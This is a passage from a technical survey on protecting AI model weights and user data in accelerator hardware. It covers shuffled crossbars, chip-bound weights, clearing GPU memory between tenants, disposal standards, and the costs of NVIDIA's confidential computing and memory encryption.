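A chip can instead store the correct weights in the wrong places. If the owner swaps the two rows in the earlier example, the same inputs produce currents of 7 and 8 microamperes instead of 5 and 10. A chip with the key swaps the inputs to match and gets the right answer. The weights stay shuffled while the chip runs, so it never has to rewrite them.

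*Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) describes a circuit, the Keyed Permutor, that reorders the inputs in groups of three according to a secret key. For an array of 128 by 128 cells, it allows about 2^109 arrangements, too many to try one by one, and adds 2.34% more transistors. In a simulated array of 256 by 128 cells, it increased delay by 5.5% and power by 9.8%, and reduced the column currents by 8.8%. The study used preset weights rather than a trained network, so it did not measure how much accuracy a stolen copy would lose.

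Zou and colleagues tested their own method, TDPP, which shuffles both rows and columns, by measuring the accuracy of four stolen image classifiers. In most settings, the classifiers did no better than guessing. A single shuffling circuit shared by all layers adds less than 0.16% to the crossbars' area and 0.26% to their power use. These tests were also simulations, and they ignored the imperfections of real cells.

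TDPP generates its key from the start-up values of the chip's SRAM or a similar volatile buffer and keeps the key only in volatile memory, so a thief cannot find a stored key while the power is off. However, someone who could read the buffer at start-up, before the chip overwrites it, would get the key.

Zou and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker loads their own model, with weights that would normally pass each input to the output unchanged, and uses the results to work out how the chip reorders the weights. To prevent this, the researchers combine the chip's key with a second key that only the authorised user has.

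The attacker may not need to guess the whole key at once. When all layers of a test network shared a key, the network was noticeably more accurate with a guess that was 74% correct than with a wrong one. Finding such a guess would still take an enormous number of attempts if the key were large enough.

Shuffling protects a fine-tuned public model less well, because it moves the weights without changing their values. If an attacker sorts the values in a shuffled row by size, they should closely match the sorted values of the same row in the public model. After putting the rows back in order, the attacker can match the columns too. None of these papers tested this attack.

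Shuffling individual bits should make such matching harder, because it also changes the values. RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard, a two-level security framework* (August 2026) describes a system that shuffles bits inside the chip and encrypts data sent to and from external memory. The added circuits increase energy use by 5% and area by 3%.

*Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning* (2025) describes RePACK, a method that rearranges the stored data according to manufacturing differences between cells. According to Peking University, another of its teams tested the method on fabricated resistive arrays. For an array with 128 columns, the difficulty of recovering the original arrangement rose to 5.77 × 10^75, and the method needed no extra clock cycles.

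### Tying the weights to one chip

Manufacturing differences can also make weights work properly on only one chip. Huang and colleagues simulated a cheap converter whose errors differ from chip to chip, then trained the network a little further to compensate for one chip's errors. The network classified about 91% of test images correctly on that chip, but only 40% to 70% on others.

Even 40% is well above random guessing among ten categories, so the copied weights would still give a thief a useful start. A thief with suitable data could adapt them to another chip, as the owner did. The manufacturer must also train every chip separately, which may be too expensive for a cheap product. *Guarder* trains the model to fail on unauthorised chips, where its performance drops to random guessing.

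In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) replaced one layer of a network with a random pattern that comes from differences in how a flash chip's cells erase. They took measurements on commercial flash memory from SK hynix. A weak erase pulse clears only some cells, in a pattern that stays the same on one chip but differs between chips. The other layers learn to work with this pattern. When idle, the chip programs all the cells in that layer to the same state, which hides the pattern until the next weak pulse.

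On average, 48.7% of the bits in the pattern differed between chips, close to the ideal of 50%. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced one chip's pattern with another's. They measured real cells but simulated the network from those measurements. The pattern also has to be present whenever the network runs, so a thief who can cut the power then may be able to read it.

Other designs derive an encryption key from manufacturing differences. The chip regenerates the key each time it runs, so there is no stored key to steal, as in *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025). *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI* describes a chip that combines external digital keys with variations in its own transistors and decrypts the weights while multiplying.

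Tying weights to a chip prevents mass copying, but a thief can still use the original chip, or query it to train an imitation, unless the chip also requires a key from outside. Huang and colleagues propose that an authorised user download such a key each time the chip starts. The chip keeps the key only in SRAM and uses it to put the inputs of at least one layer in the right order. In simulation, shuffling one layer reduced accuracy to below 20% for someone without the key. Shuffling every layer could increase the chip's area by about 50%, but shuffling only one leaves the others intact, so an attacker would have to work out or retrain only that layer.

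### Weights that wear out with use

In some memristors, each reading slightly changes the stored resistance. A designer can use this to make the model gradually less accurate, ideally before an attacker has collected enough answers to train an imitation. The authorised user restores the weights from time to time.

Lillis and colleagues note that restoring the weights uses energy and interrupts service. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier version in which the chip retrained itself on encrypted data from a base station. This required large data transfers and a chip that could train a model as well as run it. Wear also gives little protection against someone who reads the cells directly, because they need to read each cell only once.

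### Products and erasure

In-memory accelerators are already on sale. Zou and colleagues cite product briefs for cards from the American company Mythic that keep weights in flash cells and fit the M.2 and PCIe slots of ordinary computers. They argue that these standard connections could help a thief read out the weights. AI chips with resistive memory have been slower to reach the market, and RRAM-Info reports that the team behind OmniGuard regards security as a real obstacle to selling them.

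The owner of a working chip could erase the model by writing the same value to every cell. At the write speed given by Cai and colleagues, this would take milliseconds to seconds for a model the size of VGG-16. One write per cell causes almost no wear, so erasing a chip before disposal is far easier than protecting it during use. But the maker has to provide a command that reaches every cell, including any spares, and buyers should ask for one before putting a private model on the chip.

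Lillis and colleagues suggest that a chip could also erase its weights automatically when a sensor detects tampering. This would require power, so a thief could defeat it by disconnecting the chip before opening it, unless the chip had its own battery.

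## Clearing memory by overwriting it

After DRAM or SRAM has been overwritten once, no program can read the old data, even if ageing leaves a trace of it in the transistors. Most of the leaks from one program or customer to another happened because the memory had not been overwritten, and a few because it was overwritten too late. Designers therefore have to decide when to clear memory and which part of the system should do it.

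### When to clear

| Time of clearing | What stays exposed until then | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the owner releases the memory | Only data still in use | A crash skips the clearing, or someone reads the memory before it finishes |
| Before a new owner gets the memory | Data in free memory, to administrators and people with physical access | Some part of the software hands out memory without clearing it |
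| When the GPU resets or its driver starts | Everything left since the last reset | The operator keeps the driver loaded for months |
| When the machine shuts down | Everything left while the machine was running | A power cut skips the clearing |
| When the machine starts up | Data that survives the power cut | An attacker moves the memory to another computer first |

Clearing memory on release exposes leftover data for the shortest time, provided that nobody else can get the memory before the wipe finishes. Wiping a large GPU's memory takes tens of milliseconds, and a hostile kernel can copy a scratchpad in under a millisecond. A driver that wipes memory in the background therefore has to keep it out of the free pool until the wipe is done.

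Clearing on-chip memory only when a program ends can be too late. Mittal and colleagues report that in 2013 tests by Di Pietro's team, the scratchpad was already zero by the time the victim's host program exited. But the victim ran its kernel many times before exiting, and an attacker whose kernel ran between those runs could copy the whole scratchpad.

Crashes are the main argument against clearing memory only when it is released. A program that zeroes its own memory as its last step won't do so if it crashes or an administrator kills it. The driver keeps running after such a crash and can clear the memory instead, but a crash of the whole machine stops the driver too. Maurice and colleagues found that GPU memory can keep its contents through a restart. Clearing memory before handing it out covers all these cases, because a new owner can only get memory through that step.

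A system can also clear memory twice. Ghaf's *VM Memory Zeroing and Wipe on Shutdown* describes a security-hardened platform that zeroes a virtual machine's memory when the machine shuts down and again when something else requests that memory. The second wipe takes extra work but clears whatever the first one missed.

### How AMD's Linux driver changed its timing

AMD's open-source Linux driver has used several of these approaches, and its public records show how each one failed.

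Until 2019, the driver cleared device memory when a compute program (one that uses the GPU for calculation rather than graphics) requested that memory. Kuehling (2019), in *drm/amdgpu*, changed the driver to wipe compute programs' memory on release instead. Kuehling wrote that programs had to wait for the earlier clearing, which slowed them noticeably, and that a compute program's data could remain in memory that then went to some other use that did not clear it.

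This protected the data that compute programs left behind, but newly allocated compute memory could still contain old data from elsewhere, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-46229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US database of software flaws. In the reported case, the data came from page tables, which the GPU uses to locate a program's memory. People noticed the fault because it crashed RCCL, AMD's library for exchanging data between GPUs, which relied on new memory containing only zeros. Page tables are much less sensitive than prompts, and the entry mentions no theft of another user's data. The fix was to clear compute memory on allocation as well.

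AMD had meanwhile tried to avoid clearing the same memory twice. Paneer Selvam (2024) added a record of which blocks were already clean, so that the driver could hand them out immediately. This saves time, but if the record wrongly marks a block as clean, the driver skips a wipe it should have done.

*drm_buddy clear page tracking sometimes returns non-zeroed pages*, a bug report on the GPU driver, describes garbled pictures and GPU hangs in several games. Memory that should have contained zeros was full of ones. The driver had left a block marked as clean after giving it to a program that could write to it. When the program released the block, the old mark caused the driver to skip the wipe and list the block as clean again. The next program could then receive the previous one's data.

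The GPU clears the memory, so it has to be working at the time. Paneer Selvam (2024), in *drm/amdgpu*, fixed a bug in which the driver tried to wipe released memory after the part of the GPU that does the wiping had been switched off.

Deucher's change in *drm/amdgpu* then made the driver always clear memory before giving it to programs through its main allocation path. Deucher accepted that programs would wait longer for memory, but expected the record of clean blocks to shorten the wait. The change also removed the spikes in processor use that wiping memory on release had caused. Compute programs used a separate allocation path, which lacked this protection until the 2026 fix.

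### Which layer can clear what

Software can clear memory only if it can reach that memory and detect that the owner has finished with it. The table applies these two conditions to some of the leaks from earlier sections.

| Who clears | A leak it could have stopped | A leak it could not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The application | LeftoverLocals, if every kernel zeroed its scratchpad | Old prompts in copies that the application no longer tracks |
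| The serving engine | Cloudflare's leak of KV-cache pages | Data that arrives over the network after the wipe |
| The GPU driver | The pictures that Zhou and colleagues found in released memory | Cloudflare's leak, which happened within one process |
| The hypervisor or cloud provider | Strings that passed from one virtual machine to the next | Leaks between programs in the same virtual machine |
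| The GPU's firmware or hardware | The register leaks in *Whispering Pixels* | Cloudflare's leak, because the GPU doesn't know which customer owns a page |

Programmers know best which of their application's data is sensitive, but they can't erase all of it. Mittal and colleagues note that GPUs did not let users erase the memory that held kernel code, constants and some of the values passed to kernels. The compiler decides what goes into registers, so programmers can't easily clear those either.

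Hypervisors are good at clearing the host's main memory because they assign it. Keir (2010), in *RAM security*, a discussion among developers of the Xen hypervisor, explained that Xen always cleared a virtual machine's memory after the machine ended. It also cleared all memory when the server started, unless the administrator had turned this off. In the same discussion, George Dunlap pointed out that Xen did not clear the spare memory that a running virtual machine returned through a "balloon driver". Any sensitive data that the machine's own operating system had not erased could therefore go to another customer. Xen may have changed since, but it is still easy to overlook memory that a running machine gives up.

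None of this clearing reached the graphics card, which is why Maurice and colleagues' strings survived a change of virtual machine under Xen.

Shared FPGA boards are harder to clear than GPUs. Electronics For You's *When FPGAs Meet the Cloud* points out that cutting the power takes the board away from every tenant, and that the operating system or hypervisor does not always track an FPGA's on-chip memory. Randomising where programs store data makes the data harder for an attacker to find, but also scatters the memory to be cleared. The article describes SCRUM, a proposal for the operating system to clear only the memory that the departing tenant used. This should avoid damaging other tenants' data, but the operating system can clear only the memory it tracks.

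No layer can clear data that is still in use. The attackers in DeepFreeze restarted a Raspberry Pi while it was running the model they stole, so clearing memory when it was released would not have helped. Start-up code that wiped the memory before anything on the attackers' SD card ran would have stopped them.

### What clearing costs

The usual objection to clearing is that it makes a fast chip slower. For a GPU that passes from one customer to another, the cost is tiny. An H100 has 80 GB of device memory and can write at most 3,350 GB per second:

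80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds

Twenty-four milliseconds is less than a thousandth of one percent of a one-hour GPU rental. Real clearing takes somewhat longer, because no program reaches the full memory speed and the provider has to start the wipe and wait for it to finish. The GPU should write the zeros itself, because sending them from the host over a PCIe connection at about 64 GB per second would take 1.25 seconds.

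Repeating the full wipe for every request would be absurd. At ten requests per second it would take up 24% of the GPU's time, and it would erase the weights and every other customer's cache as well. A serving engine needs to clear only the pages that belonged to the finished request:

| What to clear | Size | Shortest possible time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| All device memory | 80 GB | 24 ms |
| KV cache of a 128,000-token sequence in Llama-3-70B | 42 GB | 12.5 ms |
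| KV cache of a 1,000-token prompt at 128 KiB per token | 131 MB | 0.04 ms |
| One 16-token page at 128 KiB per token | 2 MiB | 0.0006 ms |

Clearing even the 42 GB cache takes little memory traffic compared with using it. In ordinary attention, the model reads a request's entire cache to produce each new token. Clearing the cache overwrites each byte once, which takes about as much traffic as reading the cache for one token. For a 200-token answer, that adds about 0.5% to the cache traffic, and a smaller percentage to the total, since the model also reads its weights.

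Clearing takes a larger share of the time for very short answers and for newer models that read only part of the cache for each token. But with a one-word answer, most of the time goes into processing the prompt. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 trillion operations for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which takes an H100 at least 14 milliseconds at 16-bit precision. Clearing even a large cache of 512 KiB per token would take about 0.16 milliseconds, or 1% of that.

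Ibrahim and colleagues' workstation tests, in which zeroing the KV cache hardly affected response times, agree with these estimates.

AMD's developers still had good reason to complain about the delay. A program that requests memory often, such as a game loading new scenes, has to wait for the clearing each time, and the wait is noticeable even if the total work is small. Clearing in the background avoids most of the waiting if the GPU has enough free memory to hand out in the meantime. A serving engine with a nearly full cache lacks this spare memory, so clearing would sometimes delay a new request.

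The timing of clearing matters more for scratchpads because kernels are so short. Each multiprocessor of an H100 has a scratchpad of up to 228 KB and can write 128 bytes to it per clock cycle, so clearing it takes about 1,800 cycles, or roughly a microsecond. All the multiprocessors can do this at once. Clearing after a kernel that ran for ten microseconds adds 10% to the running time. Clearing only when the GPU switched from one tenant to another would add little time overall, unless the tenants took turns after every kernel.

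Memory that returns to the same owner does not need clearing for privacy. *Secure virtual machine memory allocation management via dedicated memory pools* (Adogla, Nesser and Noonan, 2016), a patent assigned to Amazon, proposes skipping the wipe when a virtual machine restarts and will soon get its memory back. This saves work, but the data stays in memory during the restart, and the host must still wipe it if the machine never returns. The patent does not show that Amazon uses the method.

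DRAM chips could also clear themselves. When a chip opens a row of cells, it copies the row into a line of amplifiers, which then write the values back. Researchers have proposed keeping one row full of zeros, copying it into the amplifiers, and then connecting them to the row that needs clearing. The zeros then overwrite the old data without having to travel between the processor and the memory. Each section of the chip has its own amplifiers, so each would need its own row of zeros.

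This would be most useful for machines that have to clear a lot of memory at start-up and servers that constantly recycle pages. It would hardly matter when a GPU passes from one tenant to another, because even a method ten times as fast as ordinary overwriting would save only about 22 milliseconds. GPU memory has therefore gone uncleared between tenants for reasons other than the speed of overwriting.

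### When a cloud GPU changes hands

When a customer rents a whole GPU, the virtual machine usually controls the card directly and the driver runs inside that machine. The provider can't rely on this driver to clear the card, because the customer may have changed the driver's settings or may crash the machine before the clearing finishes. The provider has to clear the card from outside the virtual machine, after taking the card back.

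Maurice and colleagues found that resetting the card is not always enough to clear its memory. A careful provider would reset the card to stop anything the old tenant had left running, load its own driver, and overwrite all the memory the driver can reach before attaching the card to the next virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode enforces a reset and a memory scrub once the old keys are gone, but many customers rent GPUs without it.

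Public promises about clearing memory tend to be clearer for ordinary memory than for GPUs. AWS states that when a customer stops or terminates a virtual machine, the hypervisor sets the machine's memory to zero before giving it to another customer. The data may stay in free memory until then. The promise covers memory that the hypervisor allocates, which is separate from a GPU's device memory.

AWS says that none of its operators can access the data that customers send to its accelerators. That promise covers only staff access, so AWS could keep it even if a GPU passed one tenant's data to the next. Amazon's assurance to Maurice and colleagues in 2014 did cover leftover GPU data. A buyer with a private model should ask any provider to state in writing whether it clears device memory and whether it also does so after a crash.

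AWS's command for clearing an FPGA wipes the contents of its DRAM but does not guarantee zeros, according to the accepted answer to a customer's question on AWS's forum (*dram zeroed out by fpga clear local image*, 2019). This still protects privacy, because any unrelated value hides the old data as well as zero does, but a program that assumes the memory starts at zero may fail.

Partitioning a GPU reduces how often memory passes from one tenant to another. Under NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), tenants in different partitions never receive each other's pages as long as the partitions stay the same. When the operator replaces a partition with another in the same place, the new tenant gets memory that someone else has used, and that memory needs clearing just as a whole card's would. Virtual GPUs have the same problem when one virtual machine takes over another's share.

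Time-slicing, which lets programs take turns on the whole GPU, is riskier. Introl's *Multi-tenant GPU security* warns that, unlike MIG, it does not isolate their memory. The tenants depend on the driver to clear any memory that passes between them, potentially many times a second. It is suitable only for programs whose owners trust each other.

### Checking that the memory is clear

To check whether memory is cleared between tenants, one tenant can fill it with canaries and another can then search for them. The canaries should be random and different for each block, so that a match can't be a coincidence and shows which block it came from. The tester should search for the canaries rather than for nonzero values, since a memory like that of AWS's FPGAs may be safely wiped and still not contain zeros.

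Planting only a few canaries is a false economy. Suppose that the wipe misses 0.01% of the memory, which is 8 MB on an H100, and that the tester has planted 1,000 canaries at random. The chance that all of them are in the part that was wiped properly is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 90%

so the test would usually miss the fault. Filling all 80 GB takes 24 milliseconds, and reading it back takes about as long again, so there is little reason to sample.

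Even a full search covers only the memory that the tester receives. GPUs can retire faulty memory cells and use spares instead. The retired cells may keep their old contents, which neither a wipe nor a test can reach through normal addresses. An ordinary tenant can't read them either, so they matter mainly if someone with special tools gets the card. The driver also reserves some memory for itself, which may later pass to a tenant, as the page tables on AMD's GPUs did.

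Results from one machine may not hold for another. The person who reported AMD's false record of clean blocks could reproduce the fault on a computer with a Radeon RX 6650 XT, but not on two others with different AMD cards. The test has to match the real configuration, including the driver version, the error correction setting and the way programs request memory. It should also include a case where the tester kills the first program or the whole virtual machine without letting it release its memory.

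*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a July 2025 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking that the erasing technique finished successfully, for example by looking at the tool's status and error messages. Validation means deciding whether the data is really out of reach, given how sensitive it was. Under the draft, sampling the contents after erasure is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it.

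That is reasonable for disks, because reading a large disk takes hours. But it saves almost no time for GPU memory, and AMD's driver recorded blocks as clean when it had not cleared them. Operators would do better to search the memory itself, at least after every driver or firmware update.

Mathematical proof can cover cases that testing misses. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a part of AWS's hypervisor whose developers proved that no unauthorised party can read a virtual machine's private data. The proof covers the core operations for starting, running and removing a virtual machine, so it should rule out handing uncleared memory to the next customer. It assumes the hardware and compiler work correctly. The engine runs on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processors, and nothing comparable appears to exist for a GPU's device memory.

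### Disposing of the hardware

When an accelerator permanently leaves the building, the operator has to consider attackers with laboratory equipment as well as the next program to run on it. The standard American reference on erasing data is NIST's SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard's Revision 2, the current edition, replaced the 2014 edition on 26 September 2025. It no longer includes instructions for most techniques. Except for erasing data by destroying an encryption key, NIST now refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard approved by their organisation.

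The July draft sets out three levels of erasure:

- **Clear** protects against someone who reads the device through its normal interface. Overwriting all the memory that a user can address is enough.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable.
- **Destroy** does the same and also makes the device unable to store data again.

A driver that zeroes device memory between tenants is working at the "clear" level, which suits a card that stays in the data centre. For disposal, the draft advises organisations to concentrate on memory that keeps its contents without power. That moves attention away from the GPU's device memory and towards the drives around it:

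| Part of an AI server | What it may still hold | What to do before disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory and host memory (DRAM) | Weights and prompts, for a short time | Overwrite it, or disconnect the power and wait |
| Solid-state drives | Model files, saved KV caches and logs | Use the drive's own sanitising command |
| In-memory accelerators | Weights, for years | Use an erase command that reaches every cell, or destroy the chip |

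Removing the power has long been considered enough to erase ordinary memory. BitRaser's *What is Media Sanitization as per NIST?*, a summary of earlier NIST guidance, lists both power removal and overwriting as "clear" and "purge" methods for RAM. The research on ageing transistors casts some doubt on the "purge" rating for SRAM that held the same secret for years, although nobody has recovered a model by exploiting this ageing.

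Overwriting a solid-state drive through normal write commands can leave old copies of data behind, because the drive has spare cells that the user can't address and moves data around to spread the wear. The draft also advises against overwriting a disk many times with different patterns, an old habit that adds very little protection. For secret data, it warns against relying on shredding or pulverising, because modern chips store data so densely that a small fragment may still hold some of it.

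Before buying a server, an operator can ask the vendor for a statement of volatility, which lists the memories in a product and which of them keep data without power. According to the draft, vendors describe volatility in different ways. For an accelerator, the list should include any flash memory on the card.

A cloud customer can't do any of this, because the hardware belongs to the provider and other customers may be using it. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft, the only workable way for such customers to purge stored data may be to encrypt it from the start and later destroy the key.

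## Encrypting memory so that leftovers cannot be read

A crash or a power cut can prevent leftover data from being overwritten, so encryption offers a second defence. If a chip encrypts everything it writes to memory, anyone who later reads the memory cells gets only ciphertext (data in encrypted form), and destroying one key makes all of it unreadable.

### How memory encryption works

The processor creates a random key when it starts or when a new tenant arrives, and keeps it in a part of the chip that programs can't read. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on its way back. Programs receive only the decrypted data and need no changes.

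The engine typically uses the AES cipher on blocks of 16 bytes. If equal blocks always produced equal ciphertext, a long run of zeros would show up as a repeating pattern. A common design therefore mixes in a value *T*, which the engine calculates from the block's address and a secret:

ciphertext = AES(key, data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR, which gives 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. The same data has a different encrypted form at each address. But writing it to the same address again produces the same encrypted form, so someone watching the memory can tell when a block returns to an earlier value.

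If a new tenant gets a previous tenant's memory with a new key and reads an old block before writing to it, the engine decrypts the block with the wrong key and returns noise. An attacker who chills the memory modules and moves them to another computer also gets only ciphertext, because the processor held the key and lost it when the power went off. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so finding it by trying a billion billion values per second would take about 5 trillion years on average.

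Making data unreadable by destroying its encryption key is called cryptographic erasure. It requires overwriting only the key's 16 or 32 bytes instead of gigabytes of data, and it covers data that overwriting misses, such as the copies of prompts that Ibrahim and colleagues' fix left in the host's memory. If a virtual machine has its own memory key, destroying that key makes every copy unreadable, including any in faulty cells that the hardware has retired. But this works only if the data was never in memory unencrypted and no copy of the key survives.

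### What integrity checks add

Encryption hides data but does not stop anyone from changing it. An attacker who can write to the memory could save an encrypted block and restore it after the tenant has overwritten it. The block still decrypts correctly because neither the key nor the address has changed. This replay could make a program process leftover data, such as an earlier prompt, as if it were current.

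To detect changes, a chip can store each block with a tag, which is a number computed from the data and a secret key. A 16-byte tag for every 128 bytes adds 12.5%, or 10 GB of tags for 80 GB of data, and the chip has to read the tags as well as the data. An attacker can still replay old data by putting back the old tag with it. To prevent this, the chip also needs a trustworthy counter for each block, which takes more space and time.

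Replays are much easier to stop on a link between two chips, because both ends can count the messages. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs encrypt this traffic with AES-GCM, a form of AES that adds a tag to every message. Each message uses a new counter value, and the receiver relies on its own count, so a repeated message fails the tag check.

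Cryptographic erasure does not depend on any of these checks. They protect a tenant who is still using the memory.

### A confidential session on a GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing encrypts memory on the host and uses a different kind of protection on the GPU. The tenant rents a confidential virtual machine, and an Intel or AMD processor encrypts its memory with a temporary key unique to that machine. The GPU then joins this protected area.

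NVIDIA has published few technical details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the system works on an H100 from experiments, driver code and patents. A session runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The reset deletes old keys and wipes the memory before anything else in the computer can see it.
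2. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It then blocks the host from nearly all its control registers and from the protected region, which makes up most of its device memory.
3. The driver in the tenant's virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both sides derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
4. The GPU proves its identity and state, a step called attestation. It signs a report with a key that traces back to a secret fused into the chip at the factory. The report contains hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings, which the tenant's software compares with reference values from NVIDIA.
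5. The tenant's virtual machine encrypts the weights and prompts and places them in a staging buffer, a part of the host's memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies them from there, checks them and decrypts them into the protected region.
6. The GPU computes on the decrypted data and encrypts the results before sending them back.
7. When a program releases device memory, the driver sends signed commands to zero it. A security processor on the GPU checks the signature and does the zeroing.
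8. When the tenant shuts down the virtual machine, its keys disappear, and the GPU needs a reset and a wipe before the next session.

To test the barriers in step 2, Gu and colleagues tried to read every position in a 16 MB window onto the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, and only 1,042 positions still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what those positions contain, so outsiders can't judge whether they matter.

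The researchers could not fully check how step 5 protects weights and prompts, because that software is closed source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some evidence from a later GPU, the B200. In one test, decryption calls covered 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB travelled from the GPU to the host. This suggests that all the data in that test crossed the link encrypted.

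In confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver wipes memory pages as programs free them (step 7). This partly answers the open question of whether the driver clears memory between programs. Gu and colleagues also describe a channel through which the driver normally sends scrubbing commands when confidential mode is off, but they did not test whether the driver wipes everything in that case.

The researchers did find a weakness in confidential mode. The signal that a wipe has finished is unprotected, so an attacker who controls the host could tamper with it. If this led the driver to reuse memory before the wipe finished, one of the tenant's programs might receive another's data. The attacker still could not read the protected region directly, and the researchers do not report recovering any data.

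### Which accelerators encrypt their own memory

In step 6, the H100's device memory holds the weights and the KV cache unencrypted. Only the barriers and the wiping protect them. Other NVIDIA products differ, even within one generation:

| Product | Device memory | Does the chip encrypt it? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation) | HBM, inside the GPU package | No |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | HBM, inside the GPU package | Probably not, but sources disagree |
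| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7, outside the package | Yes |
| GB10 (Blackwell), in the DGX Spark desktop computer | Shared with the processor | No confidential computing |
| Rubin | HBM, inside the GPU package | NVIDIA's public description does not settle it |

Sources disagree on whether Blackwell, the architecture of many GPUs that now run large models, encrypts its HBM. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost, the B100 introduced encryption of both HBM and NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. The researchers could not test this because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that HBM holds unencrypted weights on both Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but their detailed list of what the B200 system encrypts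 includes only the links and the command channel.

The best evidence on whether the B200 encrypts its memory comes from the release notes from NVIDIA (2025). They state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts its traffic with external memory, but the B200 entry contains no such statement. NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise encrypted HBM, so the B200 most likely relies on barriers, as the H100 does.

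The difference makes sense physically. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of GDDR7, according to NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*. These memory chips sit on the circuit board, where an attacker can reach their connections much more easily than those of HBM.

A buyer can't tell from a GPU's generation whether its memory is encrypted. The GB10, a Blackwell chip, does not support confidential computing, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum. For Rubin, NVIDIA promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean encryption or access barriers. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes Rubin's encryption as covering data that travels between GPUs and CPUs. Even specialists use the terms loosely. Wang and Oswald, for example, list "memory encryption" among Hopper's features.

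Outside researchers have studied other companies' accelerators less than NVIDIA's. Gu and colleagues mention research designs for other kinds of AI chips, whose makers have more freedom to change the hardware. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's system as the only one for accelerators that was being introduced on a large scale.

### Are barriers enough?

NVIDIA designed its confidential mode to stop software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as inserting a device into a PCIe connection to record traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur explicitly exclude sophisticated physical attacks from its scope. To read HBM directly, an attacker would have to open the GPU's package and probe dense wiring under protective layers. Gu and colleagues consider this technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

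Encryption would also have to keep up with very fast memory. An engine that processes one 16-byte block per cycle at 2 GHz handles 32 GB per second. An H100, which moves 3.35 TB per second, would need about 105 such engines. Rubin, which VentureBeat reports moves about 22 TB per second, would need nearly 700. These engines would use chip area and power and delay each read.

Jain and colleagues, whose own proposal protects weights in HBM, argue that barriers leave too much exposed. A deployed model's weights stay in the same memory for long periods, so an attacker has time to prepare. Anyone who probes the memory, or gets past the barriers through a firmware flaw, finds the weights unencrypted. The researchers cite no case of anyone probing HBM this way. One attack they do cite, Hermes, rebuilt neural networks from PCIe traffic, which confidential mode now encrypts.

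They also call the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive, but give no measurement. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 encrypts memory that moves about 1.6 TB per second, roughly half the H100's speed. The same approach might not be practical at Rubin's speed, but overhead alone seems a weak reason to rule it out.

For leftover data, a firmware flaw is a more realistic concern than probing. If a flaw caused an H100 to skip its wipe, the next tenant could receive the previous tenant's weights. If the GPU encrypted its memory and changed the key between tenants, the same flaw would expose only unreadable data. Encryption would help less during a session, because the memory controller decrypts data for any reader that the firmware allows.

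Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, which works on existing GPUs. It shuffles the weights and scatters them across physical memory, so a raw copy of the memory doesn't contain them in order. The aim is to make theft harder rather than to keep the weights secret. As with shuffled crossbars, the protection may be weakest for a fine-tuned public model.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with confidential mode on and off on one machine with eight B200 GPUs:

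| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, unmodified software | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from sending it commands, each of which has to pass through an encrypted channel. Starting one kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test program that imitated a language model, producing a token required about 181 kernel starts, and the time per token rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the whole sequence was recorded in advance, so that the GPU could run it from a single command, confidential mode added only 4% to the time.

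Encrypting traffic between GPUs slows the work further, which is why the large model lost more speed on eight GPUs than on four. Training involves more of this traffic.

Encryption also slows model loading. The B200's encrypted connection to the host carried about 10 GB per second, so a 14 GB model would take 1.4 seconds to load. An ordinary PCIe connection at 64 GB per second could load it in 0.2 seconds. The delay matters little for a service that loads its model once and runs for weeks.

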